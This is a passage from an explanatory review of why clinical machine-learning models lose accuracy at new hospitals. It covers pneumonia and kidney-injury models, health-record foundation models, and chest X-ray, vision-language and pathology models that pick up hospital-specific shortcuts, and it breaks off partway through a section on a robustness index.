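Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, think that changing one weight by hand misses the main fault. The model correctly estimated how likely a patient was to survive with the usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know what would happen without that care. Changing the weight does not provide that estimate, because the data contain little evidence of how patients with asthma would fare at home.

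The risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma depends on how a hospital treats them, so a model trained at one hospital can be wrong at another. Suppose that 6% of these patients die if they go to intensive care and 15% die on an ordinary ward. A model from a hospital that sends them all to intensive care predicts a 6% risk. A hospital that keeps them on the ward because it has few intensive care beds would see two and a half times as many deaths as predicted. The model has no input for where these patients are treated, so its output would not reveal the problem.

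### A kidney model built on veterans' records

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function, which doctors usually detect from a rise in creatinine. In 2019 Tomašev and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published a model that predicted the condition up to 48 hours ahead. They trained the model on the records of 703,782 US veterans, and its AUROC was 0.921. Researchers doubted that it would work as well elsewhere, partly because 94% of the veterans were men.

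DeepMind did not release the model, so a team at the University of Michigan rebuilt a version of it, using decision trees instead of a neural network. Cao (2024) describes the work in *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models*, and it first appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The team had records of 278,813 veterans admitted to 118 hospitals and used 178,453 of them for training and the rest for validation and testing. The rebuilt model's AUROC on the veterans in the test set was 0.820, compared with 0.889 for DeepMind's own decision-tree version. The rebuilt model lacked the billing codes that had helped DeepMind's model, so its results at Michigan are only indirect evidence about the original.

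The Michigan test covered 99,248 hospital stays. Cao then added ten trees, trained on other Michigan patients, to the model's original 160.

| Outcome in the next 48 hours | AUROC, veterans | AUROC, Michigan | AUROC, Michigan after update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kidney injury | 0.820 | 0.847 | 0.852 |
| Stage 2 or worse (creatinine at least doubles) | 0.774 | 0.655 | 0.818 |
| Stage 3 or worse (creatinine more than triples or reaches 4 mg/dL) | 0.834 | 0.798 | 0.872 |
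| Dialysis | 0.950 | 0.956 | 0.935 |

The model was much worse at identifying patients whose creatinine would double at Michigan than among veterans, and the small update reversed most of that decline. The first row alone doesn't show this, because there the model appears to work better at Michigan.

Predictions of severe kidney injury were less accurate for women than for men. At Michigan, the AUROC for any kidney injury was nearly the same in women (0.848) and men (0.844), but the two differed more for stage 3 injury.

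| AUROC for stage 3 or worse | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans, original model | 0.711 | 0.839 |
| Veterans, updated model | 0.691 | 0.828 |
| Michigan, original model | 0.763 | 0.827 |
| Michigan, updated model | 0.855 | 0.886 |

Updating the model with Michigan's records halved the gap at Michigan but slightly widened it among veterans. If too few women in the training data had been the only problem, the update should have helped women at both places. Cao then compared Michigan women who resembled the female veterans in age, race, kidney disease and heart failure with other Michigan women, and the updated model did about as well for both groups. Cao concludes that the way veterans' hospitals treat women is a likelier explanation than the women's own characteristics.

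This conclusion is much less certain than the gap at Michigan because it rests on very few patients. Only 94 women in the whole veterans' dataset developed stage 3 injury, and the test set was a fifth of that dataset, so the AUROCs of 0.711 and 0.691 probably depend on about 20 women with that injury. The interval around 0.711 runs from 0.652 to 0.770, which is too narrow because it was calculated as if repeated predictions for the same woman were independent.

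The matching also has a weakness, because Cao took veterans' other illnesses from the year before admission but Michigan patients' from the current stay. By these measures, 26% of Michigan patients had heart failure and only 14% of veterans did, although the veterans were on average 12 years older. Michigan may well treat more heart disease, but some of the difference could come from counting diagnoses over different periods. Women matched on "heart failure" may therefore not have been alike. Diagnoses from the current stay can also include some that doctors made after the prediction, which might make the Michigan results look better than they should.

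The model's AUROC also varied among the veterans' hospitals, from 0.615 at one to 0.985 at another, though chance probably explains some of the extremes at small hospitals.

### Inputs linked to the wrong field

Before a hospital can run a model, someone has to link each input to a field in the hospital's records. Mistakes at this step can look like a difference between the new hospital's patients and those at the original hospital.

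Some are unit errors. A lactate of 2 mmol/L equals 18 mg/dL. If the model expects the first unit but receives the second, and its lactate coefficient is 0.5, its log-odds are 8 too high and its predicted odds are about 3,000 times too high. Staff would soon notice an error that large, but they are less likely to notice a field that was never connected. If hospital E installs D's model without connecting the lactate field, the model treats every patient's lactate as "not measured" and gives every patient a risk of 1.2%. The system then never raises an alert, which staff could mistake for a week with few high-risk patients.

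Standard codes help, but do not solve the problem. LOINC, a catalogue of laboratory tests, has separate codes for glucose measured in serum and by an automated test strip. *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model*, which tested a kidney-injury model across several health systems, found that one code was important at some sites and the other elsewhere. All six sites recorded injectable vancomycin, an antibiotic that can harm the kidneys, under different sets of drug codes. Only the form used at the training site gave a signal strong enough for the model to detect. The sites' common data format standardised the structure of the records but did not require everyone to choose the same codes.

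Two hospitals can also have fields with the same name that staff fill in differently. In Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff assumed it was normal. No recorded values fell between 40 and 120. If another hospital entered every patient's true heart rate, most of the values would be ones for which the model had no training examples.

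Differences in recording can also cancel the benefit of richer data. *Transporting an Artificial Intelligence Model to Predict Emergency Cesarean Delivery* (2021) describes models moved between two hospitals. A model that followed the progress of labour had a lower AUROC than a simpler one when the researchers trained it without accounting for differences in how the hospitals reported labour.

### Should models be expected to fail?

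Lasko and colleagues argue that one should normally expect a model to lose accuracy at a new site. They separate causes that developers can control, such as overfitting, mismatched definitions and leaked information, from causes built into the way hospitals produce data. Tim de Dombal, whose diagnostic system did badly in Copenhagen, had come to a similar view by 1981. He doubted that he could ever build a system from one site's data that would work at others.

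Their argument about the built-in causes goes as follows. Let C be the causes of a patient's disease, E its effects in the body, Y the outcome and T the hospital. If a model had C and E, knowing the hospital would add nothing:

P(Y given C, E, T) = P(Y given C, E)

But a model receives O, the observations that staff chose to make and record, rather than C and E directly. Those choices depend on T, so the relation between O and Y can differ between hospitals even if the disease behaves identically. In the invented example, the observation "normal lactate" goes with a risk of 17% at D and 2.5% at E.

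Lasko and colleagues argue against deleting every input that varies between hospitals, because nearly all of them vary and many are useful. They note that radiologists, too, want to know who ordered a scan and why. They propose splitting the model in two. A "process model", retrained at each hospital, would estimate the patient's true state from the local record, and a shared "disease model" would predict the outcome from that state.

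Lasko and colleagues knew of no full implementation of their proposal, and the closest thing to a demonstration comes from eye scans. A system for referring patients with retinal disease had an error rate of 5.5% on its original type of scanner and 46% on another. After its developers retrained only the part that maps the layers of tissue, the error rate on the new scanner fell to 3%. The retraining worked because experts could label the layers by eye, but nobody can label a patient's true state from a health record in the same way.

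They also knew of no experiment that measured how much of the loss comes from built-in causes and how much from avoidable ones. Later studies offer a partial test. If hospital practice matters more than who the patients are, correcting for differences between patients should restore little accuracy.

The results conflict. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* (2025) reports that models generally did worse at other sites, and that reweighting the training patients to resemble those at the new site helped very little. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) compared models on matched patients. Four of its five hospitals showed a gap between internal and external validation, and at three of them the gap shrank or disappeared after matching. This counts against Lasko and colleagues, but less than it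 seems to, because researchers can match patients only on what the record contains and so may also have selected patients whose care and recording were alike.

There is also evidence that some patterns created by hospital practice still help with prediction at other hospitals. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) trained models on intensive care records, including which measurements staff had and had not taken. These patterns remained useful at hospitals with different monitoring routines, although models trained on local data did best. Doctors everywhere probably test more when they are worried about a patient, even if some become worried sooner than others.

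Lasko and colleagues are right that a hospital should not assume a model will keep its accuracy, but the evidence does not establish that local practice is the main reason when a model loses it. Their argument also cannot be used to predict how much accuracy a model will lose, and sometimes it loses none, as with the kidney model's AUROC for any injury.

### Large pretrained record models

Many newer systems start with a foundation model, a large neural network trained on millions of health records. The network often learns to predict the next event in each patient's history, much as a language model predicts the next word. A hospital can then add a small model for each outcome it wants to predict. Training on so many histories might teach the network about disease in general and not just the practices of one hospital.

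The first obstacle is vocabulary. Most of these networks turn each event, such as a high glucose result, into a token from a fixed list. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, trained a network on 2 million patients at a Toronto children's hospital and tested it on adults at a Boston hospital. The network's list had no token for 69.8% of the events in the Boston records.

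Even so, the mean AUROC across 13 prediction tasks was 0.815, compared with 0.842 for a network trained from scratch in Boston. This is a small loss for a move from children to adults with most of the vocabulary missing. But Guo and colleagues trained the final step, a logistic regression for each task, on Boston patients, so that step could adjust to how the network's output related to outcomes there. The result therefore doesn't show how well an unchanged model would perform.

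They also gave the network separate events for each test's order, sample collection and result. This raised accuracy in Toronto but made no difference in Boston. The finding fits the idea that what a network learns about workflow applies only at the hospital where it learned it, but the evidence is weak because the Boston data did not record those steps, so the network could not use what it had learned about them.

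Models lose more accuracy when no part of them is retrained. *GLoC-EHR* (2026) took three models built on records from the same Boston hospital and tested them on EHRSHOT, a public set of Stanford records. All three lost about 0.1 in average AUROC, roughly as much as Epic's first sepsis model lost when measured from the low end of its claimed range. Two of them combined the record with a language model, and at Stanford they did about as well as the third, a conventional record network.

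*Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026) also used the Stanford records, to test a network trained at NYU Langone in New York. The researchers had to drop any information that the network's vocabulary did not cover. The network still predicted new diagnoses to a useful degree without training on Stanford records, but models trained on enough Stanford patients did better.

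Describing events in words instead of codes may remove part of the problem. Guo (2026), in *PORTER*, reports a network that works from written descriptions. When the researchers reworded the descriptions, it kept 97.1% of the mean AUROC of a network trained on the new wording. Because the patients and the hospital stayed the same, the test shows that the network can handle new names for events, but not whether it can handle events that happen for different reasons. A common data format has the same limit. Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, converted 99,884 Italian admissions to a common format before applying a network trained in the United States, but conversion does not remove differences in how Italian and American doctors order tests.

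Larger networks are more accurate on a given set of records. In *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025), enlarging a network from 160 million to 2.4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) raised its AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91 for bladder cancer in US data, and from 0.83 to 0.87 for colorectal cancer. Those figures do not show whether the larger network loses less accuracy at a new hospital. To test that, researchers would have to train the same network at several sizes and compare the losses at an outside hospital. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) still describes substantial losses between institutions as routine.

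The largest projects try to avoid the problem by training on records from more hospitals. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) describes Comet, a model from Epic trained on Cosmos, a database that pools records from health organisations across the United States. A model trained on many ways of ordering tests may well depend less on any one of them. But only hospitals outside Cosmos can provide an external validation of Comet, and their number shrinks as more hospitals join.

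## Chest X-ray classifiers that recognise the hospital

An X-ray, like a health record, carries traces of the hospital it came from. Machines from different makers produce different contrast, radiographers add different markers, and each archive processes and stores images in its own way. A radiologist looking for pneumonia ignores these differences, but an image classifier (a network that turns a picture into a diagnosis) may use them.

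### How training rewards a shortcut

A computer stores an X-ray as a grid of brightness values. In the best-known study of this problem, Zech and colleagues (2018) shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 numbers, and used a convolutional neural network with about 7 million parameters. The network's first layer slides small filters across the image, each of which responds to a simple pattern such as an edge. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns, and the last layer turns them into a probability for each diagnosis.

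Training makes a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For an image with label y, which is 1 for pneumonia and 0 for no pneumonia, the loss is

loss = −[y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

A prediction of 99% for pneumonia adds 0.01 to the loss if the image is labelled as pneumonia and 4.6 if it is not. After each small batch of images, software moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

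Training strengthens the weights that detect any feature that helps to predict the label, whether or not it relates to the lungs. That feature could be a letter in the corner of the image. A feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease is called a shortcut. It may be easier to detect than the disease, since a metal "L" looks much the same in every image from one hospital, while pneumonia can be a faint shadow. Internal validation does not expose the shortcut, because the held-out images have the same letter in the same corner.

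### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. At the NIH, 1.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana. The team trained one neural network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then compared each network's AUROC on held-out images from its training sites with its AUROC on images from other sites.

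| Training images | AUROC inside | Tested at | AUROC outside | Significant loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai | 0.695 | Yes |
| NIH | 0.750 | Indiana | 0.725 | No |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH | 0.717 | Yes |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | Indiana | 0.756 | No |
| Both | 0.931 | Indiana | 0.815 | Yes |

Three of the five losses were statistically significant. The other two were both in Indiana, where only 39 images showed pneumonia, so each AUROC there is uncertain by 0.07 or 0.08 in either direction. The Mount Sinai network lost 0.046 in Indiana, nearly as much as the 0.055 that the NIH network lost at Mount Sinai, where there were thousands of cases. Indiana had too few cases to determine whether the two smaller losses are real.

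The largest fall in AUROC, from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana, is easy to misread. When Zech and colleagues tested the jointly trained network on held-out images from each training hospital separately, its AUROC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, so it did at least as well in Indiana as at either of them. The 0.931 needs explaining, because the network reached it only when they mixed the two hospitals' test images.

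### What the hospital's name is worth

The explanation is that pneumonia was nearly 30 times as common in the Mount Sinai images. The mixed test set had 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from the NIH. Applying each hospital's overall rate gives these approximate counts:

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 2,869 | 5,519 |
| NIH | 265 | 21,797 |

A program that flags every Mount Sinai image and no others would have a sensitivity of 92% (2,869 out of 3,134) and a specificity of 80% (21,797 out of 27,316). Averaging the two gives an AUROC of 0.86. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they ranked the images by hospital alone. Both figures are higher than the AUROC that either single-hospital network achieved on images from its own hospital, even though the program never examines the lungs.

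The overall AUROC of 0.931 comes mainly from pairs of images taken at different hospitals. By the same counts, these make up about three quarters of the pairs that AUROC compares. To reach 0.931, the network must have ranked about 98% of them correctly, compared with 81% of pairs within Mount Sinai and 73% within the NIH.

A network would have learned this shortcut quickly during training. If it predicted the overall pneumonia rate of about 10% for every image, its average loss would be 0.33. Predicting the rate at each image's own hospital would lower the loss to 0.22, a reduction of a third.

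A hospital that relied on the mixed result would greatly overestimate the jointly trained network's specificity. Zech and colleagues set the threshold on each test set so that sensitivity was at least 95%, as a screening programme might. Specificity was then 71% on the mixed images but only 23% in Indiana, where the network would have flagged 77% of the X-rays without pneumonia.

### Changing the disease rates on purpose

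To test whether the difference in rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five artificial groups of patients and trained a new network on each. Every group had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the split of cases between the hospitals varied from group to group. The column for hospital alone gives the AUROC from sorting the patients in each group by hospital, calculated as above.

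| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | Hospital alone | AUROC inside | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When disease rates were equal at the hospitals that supplied the training images, the network did about as well in Indiana as at those hospitals. The more the rates differed, the better it did at the training hospitals and the worse it did in Indiana. Because the training groups had the same sources, size and overall amount of disease, this is good evidence that the networks exploited the difference in rates.

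The falling scores in the Indiana column suggest that a network with a shortcut available learns less about pneumonia, which is a worse problem than an inflated internal score. The evidence for this is weaker, because all five results rest on the same 39 cases and the intervals for 0.641 and 0.732 overlap. The scores may also have fallen because the network had less varied examples of pneumonia to learn from, since 99% of the cases in the most skewed groups came from a single hospital.

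### What gives the hospital away

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital system an X-ray came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%) and 737 of 771 Indiana images (95.6%). One strong clue was the metal token that radiographers place beside the patient to mark left or right. These tokens differed between hospitals.

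Cropping out the token would probably not have been enough. The researchers divided the network's view of each image into 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. This overstates how widespread the clues are, because by the network's last layer the value for one region also depends on the parts of the image around it. Still, cropping can't remove differences in processing and compression, which affect the whole image.

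Departments within one hospital can be just as recognisable. A network separated portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. Only when the researchers looked through the images afterwards did they find that the wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones. The archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted colours, so air appeared white.

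Recognising the department, however, would help a network very little in predicting pneumonia. Pneumonia rates were 41% on the wards and 33% in the emergency department, and over nine in ten of the portable images came from the wards, so sorting by department would give an AUROC of only about 0.51. Recognising an image's source is a useful shortcut only if the label is much more common there than elsewhere.

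Part of the gap in pneumonia rates came from the labels. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, mostly inpatients who had portable scans, but the labelling there was also more liberal. Software read the radiologists' reports and counted pneumonia even when a report mentioned it only as a possibility. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, reports that in a manual check the software missed 7 of 41 positive reports and marked 7 of 81 negative ones as positive. A network that recognises the hospital can therefore also predict how liberally its reports were labelled.

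A classifier can lose accuracy on a different X-ray machine even if it hasn't learned a shortcut, because the same lungs produce different pixel values on different machines. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, trained a network to detect covid-19 on 300 images from one model of Fujifilm machine at a Spanish hospital, half of them with covid-19. At a second hospital, its AUROC fell by 0.10 on the same Fujifilm model, by 0.19 on a Carestream machine, and by 0.34, to the level of guessing, on a General Electric machine.

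The study attributes the problem to the response function, the rule that converts the amount of radiation into brightness, which is linear in the General Electric machine and logarithmic in the other two. But it used only one General Electric machine and 94 images in each test, so it cannot separate the effect of this rule from the effects of the machine's other characteristics.

### Covid-19 networks with two sources of images

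In Zech and colleagues' data, the hospital strongly predicted the label. In many early covid-19 datasets, the source of the image fully determined the label, because developers took positive images from one collection and negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt networks trained on such datasets to find out what they had learned. They later published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2021).

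They assembled two datasets. The first imitated those in published work, while the second seemed safer because both halves came from one Spanish region and one research team. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both, with the results that DeGrave and colleagues give here:

| | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Negative images | 112,120 from the NIH | 96,270 from one Spanish hospital |
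| Positive images | 408 from scientific papers and websites | 1,596 from several hospitals in the same region |
| AUROC inside | 0.995 | 0.992 |
| AUROC on the other dataset | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The networks lost 60% of the part of their AUROC above 0.5 in one direction and 47% in the other. The dataset that had seemed safer was only a little better.

DeGrave and colleagues also tested whether the loss arose because very flexible networks are unusually prone to learning irrelevant patterns. A smaller network and a logistic regression on fixed image features had the same gap. Training the networks to detect covid-19 alone, instead of 15 conditions at once, did not help either.

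The most serious alternative explanation was that the labels differed. Images in scientific papers tend to show obvious disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with clear lungs. The researchers therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of covid-19. The gap remained, so differing labels are not the main cause.

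To see what the networks relied on, the researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels with the most influence on the output. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted side markers, arrows or the edges of the image. The researchers also trained a second kind of network to make covid-negative images resemble covid-positive ones, and vice versa. This network changed the haziness of the lungs, which is a real sign of covid-19, but it also often added or removed markers and altered the brightness of the borders.

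The marker-swapping test is more direct because it changes only one part of the image. The researchers took a positive and a negative image and exchanged their side markers. The negative image's predicted risk of covid-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% when it was given the positive image's marker. The positive image's log-odds fell from 10.0 to 4.4 with the negative image's marker, which still left a predicted risk of almost 99%. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and the markers had a significantly larger effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive images, raised the predicted risk from about 1 in 76,000 to about 1 in 120. These figures come from individual examples, so they show that a marker can greatly change a prediction, but not how often it decides the classification.

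Janizek says in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays...* that changing the network's design had a limited effect, while better data had a large one. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative images. This is necessary but not sufficient, since both of Zech and colleagues' training hospitals supplied both kinds, and the difference in their rates of positive images still created a shortcut.

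A later comparison supports the emphasis on data. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023), Zhang, Griner and colleagues trained one network on COVIDx, a public covid-19 dataset, and another on images from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where positive and negative cases came from the same hospitals over the same eight months. They tested both networks on three other datasets.

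| Training images | AUROC inside | Wisconsin | Spain | Several US institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Anyone choosing between the two networks by internal validation would have picked the wrong one.

Zhang and colleagues also devised a way to look for shortcuts before training a diagnostic model. They took 46,894 normal X-rays, changed the sharpness of half of them and trained a network to tell the halves apart. None of the images showed disease, so the network could learn only the difference in sharpness. They trained a second network in the same way for contrast. On COVIDx, the sharpness network separated covid-19 images from the others with an AUROC of 0.84, and the contrast network did so with an AUROC of 0.81. On the three outside datasets, both were close to 0.5. A diagnostic model trained on COVIDx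 could therefore use sharpness and contrast as shortcuts. The test does not measure how much of the diagnostic network's loss of accuracy they caused, and a dataset that passes may still contain other kinds of shortcut.

### Shortcuts that work at the new hospital too

External validation can detect a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues warn that some keep working. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which staff took the X-ray, at hospitals that had supplied no training data. If more men than women have covid-19 at both hospitals, a network that relies partly on recognising sex will pass the external test partly by using a feature that does not show the condition of the lungs.

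Whether this happens depends on the pair of hospitals. In the second dataset, 58% of the positive images were front-to-back views, which staff often use for patients too ill to go to the X-ray department, compared with 5% of the negative ones. Sorting by view alone would give an AUROC of 0.77. In the first dataset, front-to-back views were less common among the positive images (26%) than the negative ones (40%), so an external test there would have lowered the score of a network that used this view as a sign of covid-19. A test at a third hospital where covid-19 patients mostly had bedside X-rays would have raised it.

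DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of covid-19. They reason that about half of the performance disappeared at the new hospitals and that shortcuts must account for some of what remained. They did not measure how much, so the conclusion is plausible but the size of the minority is unknown.

Treatment creates shortcuts that a classifier could use at almost any hospital. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain, which is clearly visible on later X-rays. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a network trained on NIH images had an AUROC for pneumothorax of 0.94 on images with a drain and 0.77 on those without, as cited in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026).

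An invented example shows why an external test would miss a program's reliance on chest drains. At each of two hospitals, 100 of 1,000 archived X-rays show a pneumothorax. Sixty of those 100 patients already have a drain, and so do 45 of the other 900, for other reasons. A program that detects only drains has a sensitivity of 60%, a specificity of 95% and an AUROC of 0.78 at both hospitals, so it appears to transfer perfectly. In an emergency department, where patients still need a diagnosis and nobody has a drain yet, its AUROC is 0.5.

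Testers can identify such a program by trying it on patients like those it will serve, in this case people with an untreated pneumothorax. They can also alter the suspected feature and see whether the prediction changes, as in the marker-swapping test. Much of the recent work on chest X-ray models takes the second approach.

### Models tested in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies confirm that the main public X-ray collections are still easy to tell apart. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained a network on images from four collections (from the NIH, Boston, Stanford and Spain), and it identified the source of each image almost perfectly. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports a similar test with several kinds of network, which also found recognisable differences between large, carefully curated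 datasets.

Rafferty and Rajan then trained seven network designs on each collection, using only back-to-front views to remove one obvious clue. Performance fell substantially on the other collections. Besides shortcuts, the unreliable labels could also have contributed to the drop. Software had labelled one Boston image as showing pneumonia although the radiologist's report ruled it out, and two radiologists who checked samples from Boston and Stanford often disagreed with the labels.

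In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) looked for a different kind of shortcut, in which a model uses one disease as evidence for another. Their program, also called RoentMod, adds a finding, such as fluid around the lung, to a real X-ray and leaves the rest of the anatomy largely unchanged. Two radiology readers judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. For the six findings kept for the main tests, the edit succeeded in 89% to 99% of cases.

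Researchers added one finding at a time to normal X-rays and measured how four publicly available models' scores for the other findings changed. If a model recognises each disease separately, adding a lung mass should barely affect its score for a hernia. In all four models, scores for the other findings rose. The effect was smallest overall in Ark+, a foundation model trained on many X-ray collections, but adding a mass still raised its scores for other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. In another foundation model, ElixrB, the scores for pneumonia and for fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 points.

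Some of these increases may be correct, because the edits sometimes added findings that the researchers had not requested. For most of the other findings they added, 35% to 50% of the edited images also showed an enlarged heart. For added fluid in the lungs, 92% did. But the reported changes are medians, so an unrequested finding in fewer than half of the images is unlikely to explain a large change. Cooke and colleagues raise a harder problem in the 2025 preprint of *RoentMod*: the editing may leave subtle changes that models can detect but people cannot see.

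Cooke and colleagues also used edited images as a remedy. They trained a network on real NIH images and 136,000 synthetic ones, then compared it with an existing network trained only on real NIH images.

| Finding and training images | NIH (inside) | Spain | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, real only | 0.678 | 0.664 | 0.525 |
| Pneumonia, real and synthetic | 0.746 | 0.675 | 0.549 |
| Enlarged heart, real only | 0.907 | 0.890 | 0.734 |
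| Enlarged heart, real and synthetic | 0.950 | 0.907 | 0.798 |
| Lung mass, real only | 0.810 | 0.841 | 0.565 |
| Lung mass, real and synthetic | 0.854 | 0.833 | 0.578 |

The new network responded much less to unrelated findings, but for pneumonia and lung masses most of the gain in AUROC was at the NIH. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the edited images, because the older network came from a different project and was trained differently. The new network also sometimes scored a finding too low when another was present, because each edited image had only one added finding.

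Ark+ had much higher AUROCs, including 0.877 for pneumonia in Spain and 0.748 at Stanford. However, Cooke and colleagues list it among the models trained on all the collections, so these figures are not external validation. As models train on more of the public collections, fewer remain for external testing. This problem also affects Comet, Epic's medical-record model.

Pedersen and colleagues looked for the drain shortcut in MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and radiology reports. They left the image network unchanged and trained small classifiers on the output of its successive layers. For pneumothorax in NIH images, the final classifier's AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a far smaller gap than in the earlier work.

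The model could still be relying on the drain despite that small gap. When all the patients in a group have a drain, or none do, the drain cannot help to rank them, so a model that used nothing else would score 0.5 in both groups. The AUROCs therefore show that MedCLIP's output contains other information about pneumothorax, but not how much the drain adds when the groups are mixed. The classifiers' confidence did rise in the late layers, where earlier experiments had found small, localised shortcuts. But software had produced the drain labels for patients without a pneumothorax, and when the researchers looked at five of those images, three labelled "no drain" had one.

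Many newer systems answer written questions about an X-ray and can use the wording of the question as another shortcut. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested eight systems with downloadable weights on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about Boston X-rays. Two received only the question. One of these, MedGemma-27B-text, was right 55% of the time, a higher score than two of the systems that also received the image. It scored 92% on a set of 452 questions where the finding was always present, so always answering "yes" would have scored 100%.

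The researchers then kept each question and swapped the X-ray for another patient's. When the swap changed the correct answer, a perfect system would always change its answer too. LLaVA-Med-7B never did, because it answered "yes" to everything. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15% of its correct answers in these cases, and 14% when the correct answer stayed the same. Three other question-answering systems changed about half of theirs when the correct answer changed, and an image-only model changed 60%.

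A system that gives the same answer for a second X-ray may have misread that X-ray rather than ignored it. Even the image-only model, which never received a question, kept 40% of its answers. The three question-answering systems therefore use the image, though not very accurately. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

Lotfinia and colleagues repeated the swaps on Stanford images, and every system behaved much as before. LLaVA-Med-7B still ignored the X-ray. A system that always answers "yes" is equally accurate at any two hospitals where "yes" is correct equally often, so comparing its accuracy at Boston and Stanford could not have revealed the fault.

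## Microscope-slide models that recognise the laboratory

For many newer microscope-slide models, developers first train a network on thousands or millions of slides without any diagnoses, then add a small classifier for each task. Tests since 2025 have found that these networks still record which hospital a slide came from, often more clearly than they record the disease. Training without diagnoses might have prevented this for two reasons. The X-ray networks that learned to recognise the hospital were trained on labelled images, so they could use differences in disease rates between hospitals to predict the label, whereas the slide networks had no label to predict. A large enough collection of slides might also teach a network what tissue looks like whichever laboratory prepared it.

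### How a slide becomes a list of numbers

A laboratory cuts tissue into thin sections and stains them, usually with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. A scanner then photographs the glass slide. The colours depend on how the laboratory processes the tissue and which chemicals it uses. Scanners also differ in optics, resolution, compression and software. PLISM, a public dataset that illustrates this variation, contains samples of 46 human tissue types, stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines, which makes 91 versions of nearly the same slide.

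A scanned slide is too large for a network to process at once, so software cuts it into small tiles, often 224 pixels wide. A pathology foundation model is an encoder that turns each tile into a list of numbers, called its features. Phikon, an early public model, produces 768 numbers per tile, and the larger Virchow2 produces 2,560. Developers then train a classifier on the features, usually without changing the encoder, for tasks such as detecting a tumour or predicting a mutation.

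An encoder trained on unlabelled tiles learns whatever patterns recur in them. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) point out in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that a laboratory's stain recurs as reliably as a type of cell does, so the encoder learns both. Foundation models for health records learn a hospital's practices in much the same way.

### Two versions of the robustness index

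The robustness index measures whether disease or hospital has more influence on which tiles an encoder treats as similar. Two tiles are neighbours if their lists of numbers are close. Suppose the ten nearest neighbours of a tumour tile from hospital A are as follows.

| | From hospital A | From hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 4 | 2 |
| Normal | 3 | 1 |

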